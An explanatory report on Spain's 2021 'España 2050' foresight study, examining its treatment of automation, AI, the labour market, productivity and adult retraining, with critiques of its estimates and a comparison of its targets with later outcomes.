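# España 2050 on automation, artificial intelligence and the future of work in Spain

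## What is España 2050, and where does it deal with technology and work?

España 2050 is a long-term study of Spain's economy and society that the Spanish government published in May 2021. Its subtitle translates as "Foundations and proposals for a Long-Term National Strategy". It covers nine challenges, including productivity, climate change and ageing, and contains more than 200 policy proposals and 50 numerical targets. It discusses automation and artificial intelligence in the chapters on productivity, education, training and the labour market rather than in a separate chapter. It mostly treats them as forces that could worsen Spain's long-standing problems or help solve them, depending on what the country does first.

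Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented the study on 20 May 2021 at the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *European Commission gives its backing to Pedro Sánchez's 'España 2050' strategy* (2021). The unit behind the study was the National Office of Foresight and Strategy (Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, or the Foresight Office), which the government had set up in January 2020. The office is part of the prime minister's own department and answers directly to him and his chief of staff, according to its January 2025 slide deck, *Miramos al futuro para cambiar el presente*. It practises strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions, rather than predicting a single outcome.

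The Office's closeness to the prime minister was bound to make it hard to present the study as independent of any political programme, so it brought in outside experts. More than a hundred, most of them university researchers, worked on the study without pay, according to its introduction, *Hacia una Estrategia Nacional de Largo Plazo*, from La Moncloa, the seat of the Spanish prime minister. The Office chose them for the quality of their publications and for diversity of age, gender, region, discipline and political leaning. The introduction gives a figure of more than 900 hours of study and conversation, which is about nine hours per expert if it is a total.

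Ten ministries, the Bank of Spain, the independent fiscal authority AIReF and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave technical support. But the *España 2050* web page of the Foresight Office (Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia) attributes the text only to the Office and the experts.

The four chapters on productivity, schooling, training and the labour market had 45 outside contributors between them, according to La Moncloa's list, *Expertos, expertas e instituciones colaboradoras*. Most were economists, sociologists or education specialists. One, Emma Fernández, is listed as an expert in technology and innovation, and nobody is listed with a post in computing or AI. The labour-market chapter had eight contributors, including a professor of labour law and the vice-president of an association of self-employed workers, but no one from a trade union.

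La Moncloa described España 2050 as a first proposal, "imperfect and incomplete", for a Long-Term National Strategy. Regional governments, companies, unions, universities and political parties were to correct and extend it in a national dialogue, and the finished Strategy was meant to follow in time to influence how Spain spent the second phase of EU recovery money in 2023–2026. The document therefore has no legal force, and its introduction calls even the 50 targets a tool for orientation, although it also repeatedly refers to the text as "this Strategy". By contrast, Spain's Recovery Plan, which the government prepared in parallel, had a calendar of reforms and money assigned to specific investments.

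### How the Foresight Office built it

The experts first reviewed how Spain had changed, over about four decades in most chapters, and how it compared with the rest of Europe. The Office sorted the 27 EU member states into low, medium and high performers on a set of standard economic, social and environmental indicators. On most of these indicators, Spain had risen from the low group to the medium group in thirty years, and España 2050 examines what it would take to reach the high group in the next thirty.

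That high group is the EU-8: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its figures are simple averages, so Finland counts as much as Germany. The note that names the eight countries cites a 2015 book by the economists Javier Andrés and Rafael Doménech, who had already compared Spain with Europe's eight most advanced economies.

Choosing countries by their results gives Spain targets, but it doesn't show which policies produced those results or whether the same policies would work in Spain. The eight countries also don't do well on every measure, since the study's chart of youth unemployment in 2019 shows Finland, France and Sweden above the EU average.

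The Office then projected two scenarios. The baseline scenario extends past trends and assumes no major changes, while the convergence scenario assumes reforms big enough to narrow or close the gap with the EU-8 in areas such as education, employment and productivity. The Office described both as probable futures but said neither was a prediction. It also acknowledged that using only two scenarios was a simplification, meant to highlight the choice between acting and not acting.

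España 2050 bases its case for projecting so far ahead on processes that change slowly. The introduction's notes give a persuasive example. In 1999, 32% of Spaniards born between 1965 and 1974 had a higher-education qualification, and twenty years later the figure for the same group was 37%. Most of those without a qualification in 1999 still had none twenty years later, so the qualifications of today's young adults are a good guide to those of the workforce in 2040. The introduction makes similar claims about population, the labour market and the climate.

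Technology is missing from that list of things that are easier to anticipate. The two scenarios, as the introduction defines them, differ in what Spain does, not in how fast technology moves. This is a real gap in a study that also covers automation, because a faster or slower arrival of capable machines could upset both scenarios.

In the last step, backcasting, the experts took the convergence scenario as the desired outcome and worked backwards to the measures and milestones that would lead to it. This produced the 50 targets, each with a starting value (usually the pre-pandemic average for 2015–2019) and values for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The rate of temporary employment, for instance, was to fall from 26% to 23% in 2030, 18% in 2040 and 15% in 2050. By the second quarter of 2025 it was already 15.4%, according to Randstad Research's *El Mercado de trabajo en 50 titulares* (2025).

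### Where technology comes in

The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia treated technological change as one of several megatrends, alongside ageing, climate change, the growth of cities and the reordering of global power. It chose to spread scientific and technological innovation across the chapters rather than make it a separate challenge. The *Resumen ejecutivo* shows where the subject appears.

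In Challenge 1, on productivity, digitalisation is one way to modernise Spanish firms, along with more research spending and larger companies. The Office expected the population aged 16 to 64 to shrink by 3.7 million by 2050, so growth would have to come from more output per worker and a larger share of people in work.

Challenge 2 covers schools and the education of the young, and treats technology mainly as an aid to teaching. The epilogue, La Moncloa's *Redescubrir el optimismo*, expresses the hope that 5G, sensors and big data will help schools to combat early dropout and segregation. Challenge 3 covers people already of working age. As technology transforms firms, a poorly trained workforce becomes a greater disadvantage to the country, so it proposes a national system of reskilling (training adults for a changed job or a different one) that would reach at least a million workers a year,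 employed and unemployed.

Only Challenge 7, on the labour market, deals directly with automation. It predicts that digital technology will destroy some jobs and worsen conditions for some groups in the short run, and create jobs and raise productivity later.

The epilogue of España 2050 mentions AI as one of the favourable trends that should help Spain raise productivity by half and its employment rate by 15 points. The list of government plans that the Office took into account includes a research and innovation strategy for AI but does not name the broader National AI Strategy of December 2020. The 50 targets include figures for research spending and for adults with basic digital skills, but none measures how many firms use AI or any other digital technology.

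### The labour market it started from

Any effect of machines on Spanish jobs would come in a labour market that was already in bad shape. In its opening part, La Moncloa's *Resolver las deficiencias de nuestro mercado de trabajo* (Challenge 7) calls the labour market the Achilles heel of the economy.

Spain's employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, rose from about half in 1980 to almost two-thirds in 2019 (the chapter gives 63% in one place and 65% in another). Nearly eight million more people were in work, and 70% of them were women. But the rate in 2019 was no higher than in 2008, and it was still 11 percentage points below the EU-8.

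Spain's unemployment had averaged 17% over four decades, compared with 8% in the EU-8, and had exceeded 20% in 14 of 39 years. According to the chapter, some of those counted as jobless were working off the books, but this does not fully explain the difference. Unemployment was also unusually volatile, because Spain created more jobs than other countries in good times and lost more in bad ones. Its unemployment came close to the EU-8 average only in 2005–2007, during an unbalanced boom.

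Economists outside the project interpret Spain's unemployment record the same way. Torres and Fernández (2024), in *Retos del mercado laboral español*, found that the unemployment rate had fallen below 10% only briefly in five decades, because of an unsustainable credit bubble. They put employment's exaggerated response to the business cycle first among the causes of high unemployment.

| Spain before the pandemic | Spain | EU-8 |
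|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment over four decades | 17% | 8% |
| Youth unemployment (ages 16–24), 2019 | 33% | 13% |
| Workers on temporary contracts | 1 in 4 | about half Spain's share |

In 2019, 44% of unemployed people had been looking for work for more than a year. People over 45 with little education were the most exposed to long spells of unemployment, and they are also the hardest to help through reskilling. Young people and immigrants held most of the temporary contracts, many of which were short and followed by another. The chapter describes a dual market in which established firms offered stable, productive jobs, while there were also many small, unproductive companies whose workers moved between insecure jobs and unemployment.

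Between 1995 and 2018, mid-paid routine jobs in offices and factories declined across Europe as firms automated them, while higher-paid jobs such as legal advice and lower-paid jobs such as care work grew. Economists call this job polarisation. But the chapter attributes Spain's employment problems partly to too little technology. Firms that were small, short of skills and slow to adopt new tools tended towards low-value activities that relied on cheap, temporary labour. The other cause it names is the legal framework for employment. By this account, more digitalisation would be part of the solution, even though some workers would lose out.

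### Praise and objections

At the launch, Maroš Šefčovič, the European Commission vice-president responsible for foresight, called Spain "an example to follow" and said he hoped other member states would do something similar, The Diplomat in Spain reported. The Commission was itself involved in the project, since its research centre had supported the work and three of the centre's staff had contributed to the chapters on productivity and the labour market.

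The same caution applies to the economists Andrés and Doménech (2021), who had worked on the productivity and labour-market chapters respectively and whose book partly informed the EU-8 comparison. Five days after the launch, in *Una estrategia de bienestar social a largo plazo*, an article for *El País*, they welcomed a broad and useful set of targets, "not predictions", that parties could build agreements on and voters could use to judge whichever government was in office. Their argument that closing gaps of this size takes several parliaments is still a good one. They estimated that Spain had taken half a century to halve its shortfall in adult education.

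The conservative Partido Popular, the main opposition party, attacked España 2050. Three days before the launch, its leader, Pablo Casado, demanded that European funds improve well-being now and not in 2050, according to a statement by the Partido Popular (2021). In a speech on launch day, he called it an insult to talk about the next thirty years to a country with so many dead from Covid and so many out of work, and contrasted the "real" Spain with the "virtual" one of 2050. According to the party's record of the speech, *Casado responde al proyecto "del Gobierno líquido y de la política gaseosa"* (2021), he also complained that the government meant to pay for pensions by admitting hundreds of thousands of immigrants when it should be creating jobs.

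Casado had a case on timing, since the study offered nothing to people who were unemployed that spring. His charge about immigration was less fair, because the study recommends raising employment among women, young people and the over-55s as well as more legal immigration. He did not dispute its diagnosis of the labour market, and he too complained about mass unemployment. But his reaction was a serious political setback, because a strategy meant to outlast several governments needs the support of the party most likely to form the next one.

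The farmers' union Unión de Uniones raised a more practical objection than the parties did. It called the sections on agriculture and rural areas a daydream full of good intentions, according to El Mirón de Soria's *España 2050, una "ensoñación" con buenos propósitos*. It found the work academically well constructed but useless for planning, because it named no means, measures or instruments for reaching its goals. That criticism would be too harsh for the study as a whole, which contains over 200 proposals. La Moncloa also estimated that the social improvements would require about eight points of GDP in extra public spending by 2050, to be covered by higher tax revenue. But the study does not specify who would do what, by when, or from which budget. The Office had left those details to the Strategy that would follow the dialogue.

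### What became of the dialogue and the targets

For the dialogue, the Foresight Office set up working groups with 180 public and private institutions and held discussions in 17 cities, one in each of Spain's autonomous communities. According to its 2025 slides, the dialogue included 100 round tables and 37 citizens' workshops, and more than 25,000 people took part.

The projects that those slides list up to 2024 do not include a finished Strategy. They include a podcast, a book of essays by Spanish writers, a study of Europe's economic security, a report on AI called HispanIA 2040, and the 2021 document itself, now labelled a "long-term national strategy", a title it had originally disclaimed. In July 2026, the National Office of Foresight and Strategy's English page, *Spain 2050*, still described the text as a first proposal "that we are now expanding". That page gives the aim of the dialogue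 as a "shared vision" of the country, whereas the 2021 introduction had promised a Strategy. The dialogue had 25,000 participants, so turnout was evidently not the problem, but participation is no substitute for an agreement between parties. The introduction had itself warned that long-term policies without such an agreement tend to be abandoned halfway.

The Office kept the targets in use by turning them into a public dashboard, the *Brújula del país* ("the country's compass"), which regroups the indicators under six headings: economy, education, employment, environment, inequality and poverty, and the welfare state. Each indicator gets a grade for "observed change" on a five-step scale from "big advancement" to "big throwback".

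This is close to what Andrés and Doménech had asked for. In the version online in May 2026, the National Office of Foresight and Strategy marked five of the 17 education indicators as having gone backwards. The grading still has two weaknesses as a check on governments. The office is grading progress towards targets it set itself, and it still works for the prime minister. The grades are also based on change, so an indicator that moves in the right direction can be marked as an "advancement" while remaining well short of its 2030 target.

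## What did it expect automation to do to jobs?

The Foresight Office expected technology to eliminate some occupations by 2050, create others and change most of the rest. It did not make its own forecast of how many jobs Spain would lose. In Challenge 7, the labour-market chapter of España 2050, it worried more about what would happen to workers during the transition and about Spain having too few workers than about permanent mass unemployment.

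España 2050 gives examples of job losses in which one accountant with powerful digital assistants does the work of several, and a forestry technician with a fleet of drones and brush-clearing robots replaces a crew of rangers. The jobs most at risk consist mainly of physical or repetitive mental tasks that a cheap or mid-priced machine could do.

Some of the new jobs would come from technology itself (programmers, data scientists, remote robot operators and, less plausibly, Minecraft gardeners). Others would come from ageing and the green transition. The chapter expects clean energy and recycling to raise employment by about 250,000 people "on average per year" until 2050. This probably means that 250,000 more people would be in work in a typical year than without green policies, since the government plans behind the figure make that comparison. If it meant 250,000 new jobs every year, the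 total would exceed seven million, several times the overall rise in employment that the Office was aiming for.

España 2050 expected most workers to keep an occupation but do it differently. The chapter cites an OECD estimate that about 30% of Spanish jobs will change significantly, with more demand for technical, reasoning and social skills.

The Office also expected routine mid-level jobs to keep disappearing, though the evidence for job polarisation in Spain is more mixed than the chapter suggests. The chapter cites a 2019 paper by Oesch and Piccitto on Spain and three other countries to show that satisfying jobs have multiplied, but its title calls polarisation a "myth" and describes "occupational upgrading" instead.

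### Why the estimates of jobs at risk disagree

España 2050 says that every recent estimate of job losses had failed or was on the way to failing. This was premature, because of the four forecasts it cites, the World Economic Forum's covered 2015–2020 but Forrester's ran to 2027. The chapter also says that many occupations will certainly disappear, right after saying that nobody can predict the number of jobs.

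It then charts six estimates of the share of Spanish jobs at high risk of automation, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, Arntz and colleagues, PwC, BBVA Research, CaixaBank Research, and Josten and Lordan. The estimates vary widely. The economist Lladós (2018) reports in *La transformación del empleo en España derivada de la automatización* that CaixaBank Research put 43% of Spanish jobs at high risk, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put the figure at 12%.

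CaixaBank Research followed a method that Frey and Osborne introduced in 2013. Frey and Osborne scored more than 700 American occupations on how easily computers could take them over, giving lower scores to those that needed social intelligence, creativity or dexterity. The high-scoring occupations employed 47% of American workers. CaixaBank Research applied similar scores to Spain's labour force survey and counted a job as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 66%.

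Arntz and colleagues started from an OECD survey that asked adults what they did at work. Suppose bookkeeping as an occupation scores 75%. The occupation method counts every bookkeeper as high-risk. But some bookkeepers also advise clients or train colleagues, and if each person gets a separate score, many fall below the threshold. This is why the task method gave only 9% for the United States. In Spain, it put another 20% of jobs at risk of partial automation, where the worker would stay but the work would have to be reorganised.

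The task method describes what people do more accurately, but its lower figure is reliable only if its assumptions about what machines can't do are correct. The survey data date from 2012, and the tasks that kept many workers below the threshold included communicating, solving problems and dealing with complex information. Many of these tasks now give workers less protection from automation.

These figures are not forecasts of layoffs, because a firm may find it too expensive to automate a job that a machine could do. Lladós expected this to matter a lot in Spain. Spanish work was more repetitive than the European average but less standardised, which made it harder to turn into instructions for a machine, and low wages gave firms less reason to automate. Lladós therefore expected the effects to arrive late, but to be larger than in neighbouring countries because Spain had more low- and medium-skilled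 workers doing tasks that machines could take over.

### Does technology always create more jobs than it destroys?

The Office expected automation to create more jobs than it destroyed in the medium and long run, whatever the short-run losses. According to La Moncloa, technology "always" does this, because firms with better tools become more productive, earn more, reinvest, grow and hire.

España 2050 cites as historical evidence that a larger share of Spain's whole population has a job today than in 1850, despite the arrival of the telephone, the car, the computer and the internet. This is good evidence against the view that machines must steadily reduce employment. But the share also depends on the number of children and pensioners and on how many women have paid jobs, so its rise doesn't show that technology created the work. Nor does it account for working hours, which fell in Spain from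 an average of 42 a week in 1980 to 37 in 2019.

The chapter also notes, citing a 2020 book by Andrés and Doménech, that the countries that have automated most tend to have less unemployment. This is weak evidence about cause, because countries with many robots also tend to have better-trained workers, larger firms and different labour laws, and Challenge 7 attributes Spain's unemployment to these same factors. Low unemployment may also encourage automation, since firms have more reason to buy machines where workers are scarce.

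The most direct evidence comes from studies of firms that installed industrial robots between 1990 and 2016, which the chapter cites as examples of automation followed by hiring. But a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival that hasn't automated, and its figures don't include the jobs the rival loses. Studies of whole economies avoid this problem, and the chapter cites one by Graetz and Michaels on robots in several countries. As Lladós summarises it, they found no appreciable effect on total employment between 1993 and 2007, but a shift away from less-skilled workers. This is reassuring about mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that robots increased the total number of jobs.

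The best support for the Office's view is a 2016 study of European regions by Gregory and colleagues, which Lladós also describes. It compares the jobs that technology replaced between 1999 and 2010 with those created by cheaper production and higher spending. Overall, clearly more jobs were created than replaced, although results differed widely between regions.

All of this evidence comes from technologies that mostly took over routine tasks. People could move to work that machines couldn't do, and extra spending created more of that work. If AI can also do much of the new work, higher demand for goods and services may not raise demand for workers. The record before 2020 supports the claim that automation has not reduced total employment in the long run, but it can't show whether that will always be true.

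### Creativity and reasoning

Challenge 7 is inconsistent about which abilities would remain human. In one passage, La Moncloa expects automation to spread to work where creativity and versatility matter, such as medical diagnosis, legal advice, translation, writing, composing music and graphic design. Three pages later, it lists creativity and deductive reasoning among the skills that machines and algorithms can hardly replace.

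A charitable reading is that machines would take over particular creative tasks while people with creative skills directed them. This fits a designer who chooses among machine-made drafts fairly well, but it doesn't support the claim about deduction. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-open problems in mathematics, the purest form of deductive reasoning, and were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Programming was also one of the occupations that the chapter expected technology to create. The chapter's first passage has held up much better than its second, which matters because the second is advice to workers about which skills to learn.

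### The arithmetic of a shrinking workforce

Eurostat projected that Spain's working-age population would fall by 3.7 million, or 12%, with almost all of the fall coming after 2030. If about 65% of working-age people still had jobs, as in 2019, Spain would lose roughly 2.4 million workers. The Office's own figure is 2.5 million.

España 2050 proposed raising the employment rate to 80% to make up for a shrinking working-age population. If that population fell by 3.7 million, to about 27 million, an 80% rate would mean between 21 and 22 million workers, compared with about 20 million in 2019. La Moncloa gives the gain as 1.5 million. With the smaller population, an 80% rate would mean about four million more workers than the 2019 rate would.

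Immigration matters almost as much. The projection is based on net immigration to Spain of 191,000 people a year. With 255,000 a year, the working-age population would shrink by 1.8 million, about half as much as projected.

The 80% target is only slightly above the 78% that the employment rate would reach if the 1995–2019 trend continued. But that trend owed a lot to women entering paid work, and their employment rate, which doubled from 28% in 1980 to 57% in 2019, can't double again.

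The starting rate appears in the chapter as 62%, 63% and 65%, and all three figures are correct:

| Starting rate | Period | Population in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Average for 2015–2019 | Ages 16–64 |
| 63% | 2019 | Ages 15–64 (OECD data, for long comparisons) |
| 65% | 2019 | Ages 16–64 |

Including 15-year-olds lowers the employment rate because they are too young to work legally in Spain. The five-year average is lower than the 2019 figure because employment was still recovering from the financial crisis, so reaching 80% takes a rise of 18 points from the average but 15 from the 2019 figure. The definition also counts everyone in work, including people over 64, so later retirement would raise the rate even if nobody younger found a job.

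This calculation does not include automation. The Office estimated how many people would be available and what share of them should work, but not how many workers employers would want. If machines took over a large part of the work, the loss of 3.7 million people would cause less of a shortage, and an 80% employment rate would be much harder to reach.

### Platform work and social protection

España 2050 expected permanent, full-time employment to lose ground to freelance and on-demand work, as firms bought tasks instead of hiring people and paid for results instead of hours. As evidence, it cited a European Commission survey in which 18% of Spain's workforce had worked through a digital platform by 2018. That figure overstates the importance of platform work because it includes people who did it less than once a month. The survey counted platform work as a main job only for people who did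 it more than 20 hours a week and earned over half their income from it.

España 2050 expects this kind of work to bring flexible hours and new opportunities, especially for young people and those in depopulated areas, and notes that most self-employed people in Spain had chosen self-employment. It also warns of low pay, weak bargaining power and competition from remote workers abroad. Spain's welfare state assumes a permanent job with one employer, so people without one could lose much of their protection.

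The Office argued that government should help people move to other work, mainly through reskilling, rather than preserve jobs that technology was going to eliminate. In support, it cites a study by Cortes, which found that workers who left routine jobs in an earlier wave of automation had faster wage growth than those who stayed. But the people who left may have been the ones with the best alternatives, so the study is weak evidence of how a laid-off office clerk of 55 would fare.

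The chapter proposes a charter of rights for all workers, employed or self-employed, covering areas such as health, discrimination and data protection. It would also let self-employed people without staff bargain collectively. Benefits would depend on need as well as work history, and general taxes would pay for part of them. Spain had already made a similar change in health care, and in 2020 it created a minimum income for poor households. I think this is the soundest part of the chapter, because it would help whether automation was fast or slow.

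Spain's cabinet approved the "Rider Law" on 11 May 2021, nine days before the launch of España 2050, so the study can't have prompted it. The law presumes that couriers are employees if a delivery platform manages them through an algorithm, and it entitles workers' representatives to information about algorithms that affect working conditions. It moved one group into ordinary employment, whereas the Office wanted a common set of rights for everyone, including people who remained self-employed.

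The labour reform of December 2021 came much closer to the chapter's proposals. España 2050 had recommended three main types of contract, namely permanent, temporary (for short-term needs and replacing absent staff) and training. The reform, which the government agreed with the main unions and employers' associations, adopted much the same scheme and abolished the contract for a specific job or service, a common form of temporary hiring. It also created a permanent successor to the pandemic furlough scheme, as the chapter had proposed. But the government was already planning labour reforms in its Recovery Plan, so the resemblance doesn't show that España 2050 caused the 2021 reform.

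### The 2030 targets

Spain reached several of the chapter's 2030 employment targets years early. *El futuro del trabajo*, a report from the business school IESE (Blázquez, Arribas and colleagues, 2025), includes Labour Ministry data for the end of 2024.

| | Average 2015–2019 | Target for 2030 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 18% | 12% | 10.7% |
| Youth unemployment rate | 40% | 30% | 24.9% |
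| Workers on temporary contracts | 26% | 23% | 15.5% |

The youth unemployment target covers ages 18–24 and the outcome covers ages 16–24, but this difference is too small to explain the improvement. Spain's unemployment rate was still almost twice the OECD average in 2024.

The temporary-work target now looks far too cautious, because Spain nearly reached the figure set for 2050 within three years of the reform. At the end of 2024, 41% of workers aged 16 to 24 had temporary contracts, whereas España 2050 had put the figure for young workers at 71%. Some of the change is only in legal status, because a seasonal worker can have a permanent contract and still spend months of the year without work. España 2050 had also noted that people were leaving permanent jobs more often even before the reform. How long jobs last would be a better test than the share of contracts that are temporary.

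España 2050 set a target of 68% for the employment rate in 2030, and lower unemployment could account for most of the increase. The averages for 2015–2019 imply that about 76% of working-age people either had a job or were looking for one. At that level of participation, unemployment of 10.7% would give an employment rate of between 67% and 68%. The 2050 targets of 80% employment and 7% unemployment require participation of about 86%, so Spain would also have to draw in millions of people who aren't looking for work.

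### What Spanish companies expect from AI

The fall in unemployment up to 2024 is weak evidence of AI's effect, because companies were only starting to use AI. Blázquez and colleagues surveyed the heads of human resources at 81 prominent companies in 18 sectors in Spain and interviewed 17 of them. Although 63% of the companies had a plan for adopting AI, 59% said they were less than a quarter of the way there.

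Most companies did not expect significant job cuts in the short term, but 26% expected AI to eliminate certain roles by 2029, and 34% expected it to create new AI-related jobs by then. These percentages don't show whether AI will add jobs overall, because they count companies regardless of how many jobs each one expected to cut or create.

The survey is also a poor guide to the small firms that make up most of Spain's economy, and it records managers' expectations rather than changes in their payrolls. It most strongly supports the Office's least dramatic prediction, that most jobs would change. More than 90% of the companies named AI, automation and new customer demands as the main forces changing the kinds of workers they need. Many still planned to recruit, and 59% expected to be hiring more university graduates by 2030.

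## How were digitalisation and training meant to raise productivity?

With the working-age population set to shrink, the Foresight Office counted on higher output per hour for most of Spain's growth. It wanted firms to adopt digital technology, spend more on research and grow larger, and workers to stay in education longer and retrain during their careers. By 2026 unemployment had fallen considerably, but Spain was no closer to its European neighbours in output per hour.

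### Why Spanish productivity was low

Spain produced 42 euros of output per hour worked in 2015–2019, compared with 53 euros in the EU-8, according to the Government of Spain's *Being more productive to grow better*, the English text of Challenge 1. Both figures are adjusted for price differences between countries.

Most Spanish industries, including manufacturing, finance and IT services, were less productive than their EU-8 counterparts. The Office therefore disagreed with the explanation often given in Spain, that tourism and construction cause the gap. If the mix of industries were the main cause, Spain would have to give up jobs in hotels and on building sites to become more productive.

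The Office described a vicious circle in which managers and workers with little education find it hard to use new technology or develop their own products, so firms settle into simple, low-value activities. Those firms need few skilled people, which gives the young less reason to study, and the next generation of managers is poorly educated too. Scarce venture capital and some rules that become stricter as a firm grows make this worse, as does the easy use of temporary contracts, which discourages employers from training staff who will soon leave.

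This account draws on several large gaps between Spain and the EU-8. About 36% of Spanish employers had a low level of education, compared with 12% in the EU-8. Spanish companies spent 0.7% of GDP on research and development (R&D), compared with 1.9% in the EU-8. Firms with fewer than 20 workers provided 45% of employment in Spain and 35% in the EU-8.

The gaps in digital technology were smaller. Before the pandemic, 11% of Spanish firms used big data, against 15% in the EU-8, and about 20% of small and medium-sized firms sold online, against 26%. Spain ranked second in the EU for digital public services and fifth for connectivity, but 13th for businesses' use of digital technology. A gap of four percentage points in big data use can't explain much of a productivity gap of one fifth. Slow adoption looks more like a result of weak management and small firm size than a separate cause of low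 productivity, and subsidised software would do little for a company whose managers can't use it.

The vicious circle explanation doesn't show how much each link contributes. The Office made education its top priority but didn't estimate what Spain would gain by starting with regulation or finance, which could change sooner.

### Research, technology and larger firms

The Office wanted R&D spending to rise from 1.2% of GDP to 3% in 2030 and 4% in 2050. The first increase is by far the steeper. Spain had taken more than thirty years to get from 0.5% to 1.3%, and 3% would put it above what the EU-8 were spending in 2015–2019. More public money would not be enough, because companies accounted for most of the shortfall and 49% of state funding for R&D had gone unused in 2019. This was partly because much of the funding came as loans, which put off young companies. The Government of Spain proposed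 simpler applications, more direct grants where a project needed them, and checks afterwards on what the money had achieved.

España 2050 proposed subsidies for equipment and training to speed up digital adoption. These would vary by sector and firm size, with special attention to the self-employed. It also called for more fibre and 5G, more robots in factories, and a single online platform where small firms could deal with the public administration. Public institutes modelled on Germany's Fraunhofer network would help companies of all sizes solve technical problems.

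The Office proposed a public-private venture capital fund and a mentoring scheme to help firms grow. Under the scheme, large companies would teach management practices to medium-sized ones, which would later teach the smallest. Mentoring fits the diagnosis well because it deals directly with poor management. But apart from a call for "trusted environments", the chapter gives large companies little reason to help possible competitors.

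España 2050 aimed to reduce the share of employment in firms with fewer than 20 workers to 35%, the EU-8 level, by 2050. It set no target for firms' use of technology, so it is unclear how far the digital part of the plan was meant to advance by 2030.

### How the growth figures add up

GDP growth is roughly employment growth plus growth in output per worker. The Office aimed to raise output per hour by 50%, from 42 euros to 63 in 2050, which is about 1.4% a year over thirty years. Reaching the 80% employment rate would add about 0.2% a year. If working hours barely change, the total is close to the Office's figure of 1.5% for GDP growth.

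Employment is more important than it looks from the 0.2% figure. If the employment rate stayed at its 2019 level, the shrinking population would reduce annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Even with the full 50% gain in productivity, GDP would then grow by only about 1% a year, within the 0.3% to 1.1% range the Office projected without major reforms.

The chapter cites Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Germany as evidence that a 50% gain is possible. They raised output per hour by between 51% and 68% from 1989 to 2019 without lower employment rates. This shows that rich countries can achieve such a gain, but it is weaker evidence that Spain can, because Spain's output per hour rose by only about a fifth between the 1990s and 2019.

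| | Spain's income per head (2015 euros) | Gap with the EU-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30,720 | 21% |
| 2050, baseline using 1996–2018 trends | 31,461 | 37% |
| 2050, baseline using 2010–2018 trends | 40,743 | 18% |
| 2050, strong growth in productivity | 44,664 | 10% |

These projections don't quite match the surrounding text. España 2050 says that growth of 1.5% would allow Spain to close its income gap with the EU-8, but the projection still puts Spain 10% behind in 2050, and a 10% gap is also the official target. The report also warns that Spain would fall further behind without reform, which happens in the lower baseline, but in the upper one the gap narrows a little.

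The two baselines differ only in which past years they extend into the future. That choice changes projected income per head in 2050 by more than 9,000 euros, while the reform scenario is about 4,000 euros above the upper baseline. The projections are therefore a poor guide to how much the reforms would raise income.

In all three scenarios for 2050, the EU-8 continue on their past trend. If AI raised productivity faster there than in Spain, Spain could reach 63 euros an hour and still miss its income target.

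### Schools, universities and digital skills

In 2018, 40% of Spaniards aged 25 to 64 had no more than compulsory schooling, compared with 17% in the EU-8. Challenge 3 of España 2050, *Improve the training and requalification of our population*, sets a target of reducing Spain's share to 15% by 2050.

The share of adults without a further qualification will fall somewhat even without reform, as older people with little schooling retire. Among Spaniards born between 1985 and 1994, it is already 30%. The Office also set targets for each new group of young adults, under which 93% of those aged 25 to 34 would have a further qualification in 2050, up from 70%. If Spain met all these targets, about 18% of people aged 25 to 64 would still lack one, assuming age groups of similar size. Reaching 15% would also require some adults to return to education and qualify.

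For schools, the priorities were to reduce the number of pupils repeating a year or dropping out, and to improve results for those who stayed. Challenge 3 extends this to vocational training and university. The curriculum would put more weight on learning how to learn, critical thinking, communication and teamwork, on the grounds that nobody can predict exactly which skills employers will want. Many degrees would become broader and less academic. Teaching would mix online and classroom work. AI systems would give months of warning that a student was at risk of dropping out, though the Office acknowledged that this raises ethical problems.

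Public universities get much of their funding according to how many students they enrol, so they gain little from being demanding. The Office proposed basing part of their funding on whether graduates find work, with an adjustment for students' social background. It also wanted grants and career guidance to steer students towards degrees that employers were asking for. Engineering, industry and construction made up almost 25% of job offers but only 15% of students, while education, arts and humanities had almost 25% of students and 3% of offers. Steering students this way is hard to reconcile with the report's admission that future skills are unpredictable. Students who follow today's job advertisements will graduate several years later, when demand may have changed, and the enrolment figures in this comparison date from 2013–2014.

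The digital skills target is the least realistic of the set. In 2015–2018, 55% of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills, and the Office wanted 70% by 2030 and everyone by 2040. The EU-8 had only reached 69%.

To improve teaching, the Office wanted to double spending per student in post-compulsory education, to Denmark's level. It said that Spain could afford this because there would be 200,000 fewer people aged 16 to 24 by 2050, and it put the extra cost at only 0.4 points of GDP. But that age group has about four million people, so its decline would save little. The cost looks low mainly because the Office assumed that GDP would grow as in the reform scenario, and better education was supposed to produce that growth. In an economy the size of 2019's, the same doubling would cost about 1.5 points of GDP.

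### Retraining a million workers a year

The goal of retraining at least a million people a year is based on a 2014 survey in which 4,000 Spanish workers rated, from 0 to 10, how likely their skills were to become outdated within five years. The Office counted a score of 7 or more as a need for retraining, which applied to 19% of the least educated workers and 29% of the most educated. It then applied these rates to the better-educated population expected in 2050 and estimated that about a quarter of some 23 million people would need retraining every five years, or a little over a million a year.

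This is a rough guess at best. It uses workers' worries in 2014 to measure how fast skills expire, and assumes that people without jobs are in the same position as those with them. The Government of Spain acknowledged in a note that digitalisation would increase the need in many occupations. That now looks like an understatement, since the survey predates AI systems that can write, translate and program.

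A million people is also far fewer than the 2.9 million employees who took company courses in 2019. But those courses were short and did not reach the people who most needed them. Their average length in large companies had fallen from 22 hours in 2007 to 11. About 92% of large companies trained staff, compared with 15% of those with fewer than ten employees. Participation in public courses for people in work had fallen from over a million in 2008 to 116,000. Spain spent about 350 euros on training per unemployed person, compared with 3,000 in the EU-8.

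The Office's main idea was to bring adults into existing vocational colleges and public universities. These would offer short courses to employed and unemployed people together, at times that fit around work and family. By 2050, campuses would have as many students over 25 as under. Companies would remain important training providers, and unions and employers' organisations would help design courses.

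The Office proposed that companies be allowed to get their training accredited, so that workers could combine it with college and university courses to earn a qualification. People could also get formal recognition for skills learned on the job, as in France and Norway. This could make a big difference in Spain, where more than ten million adults have no vocational or university qualification, although some have skills they can't prove.

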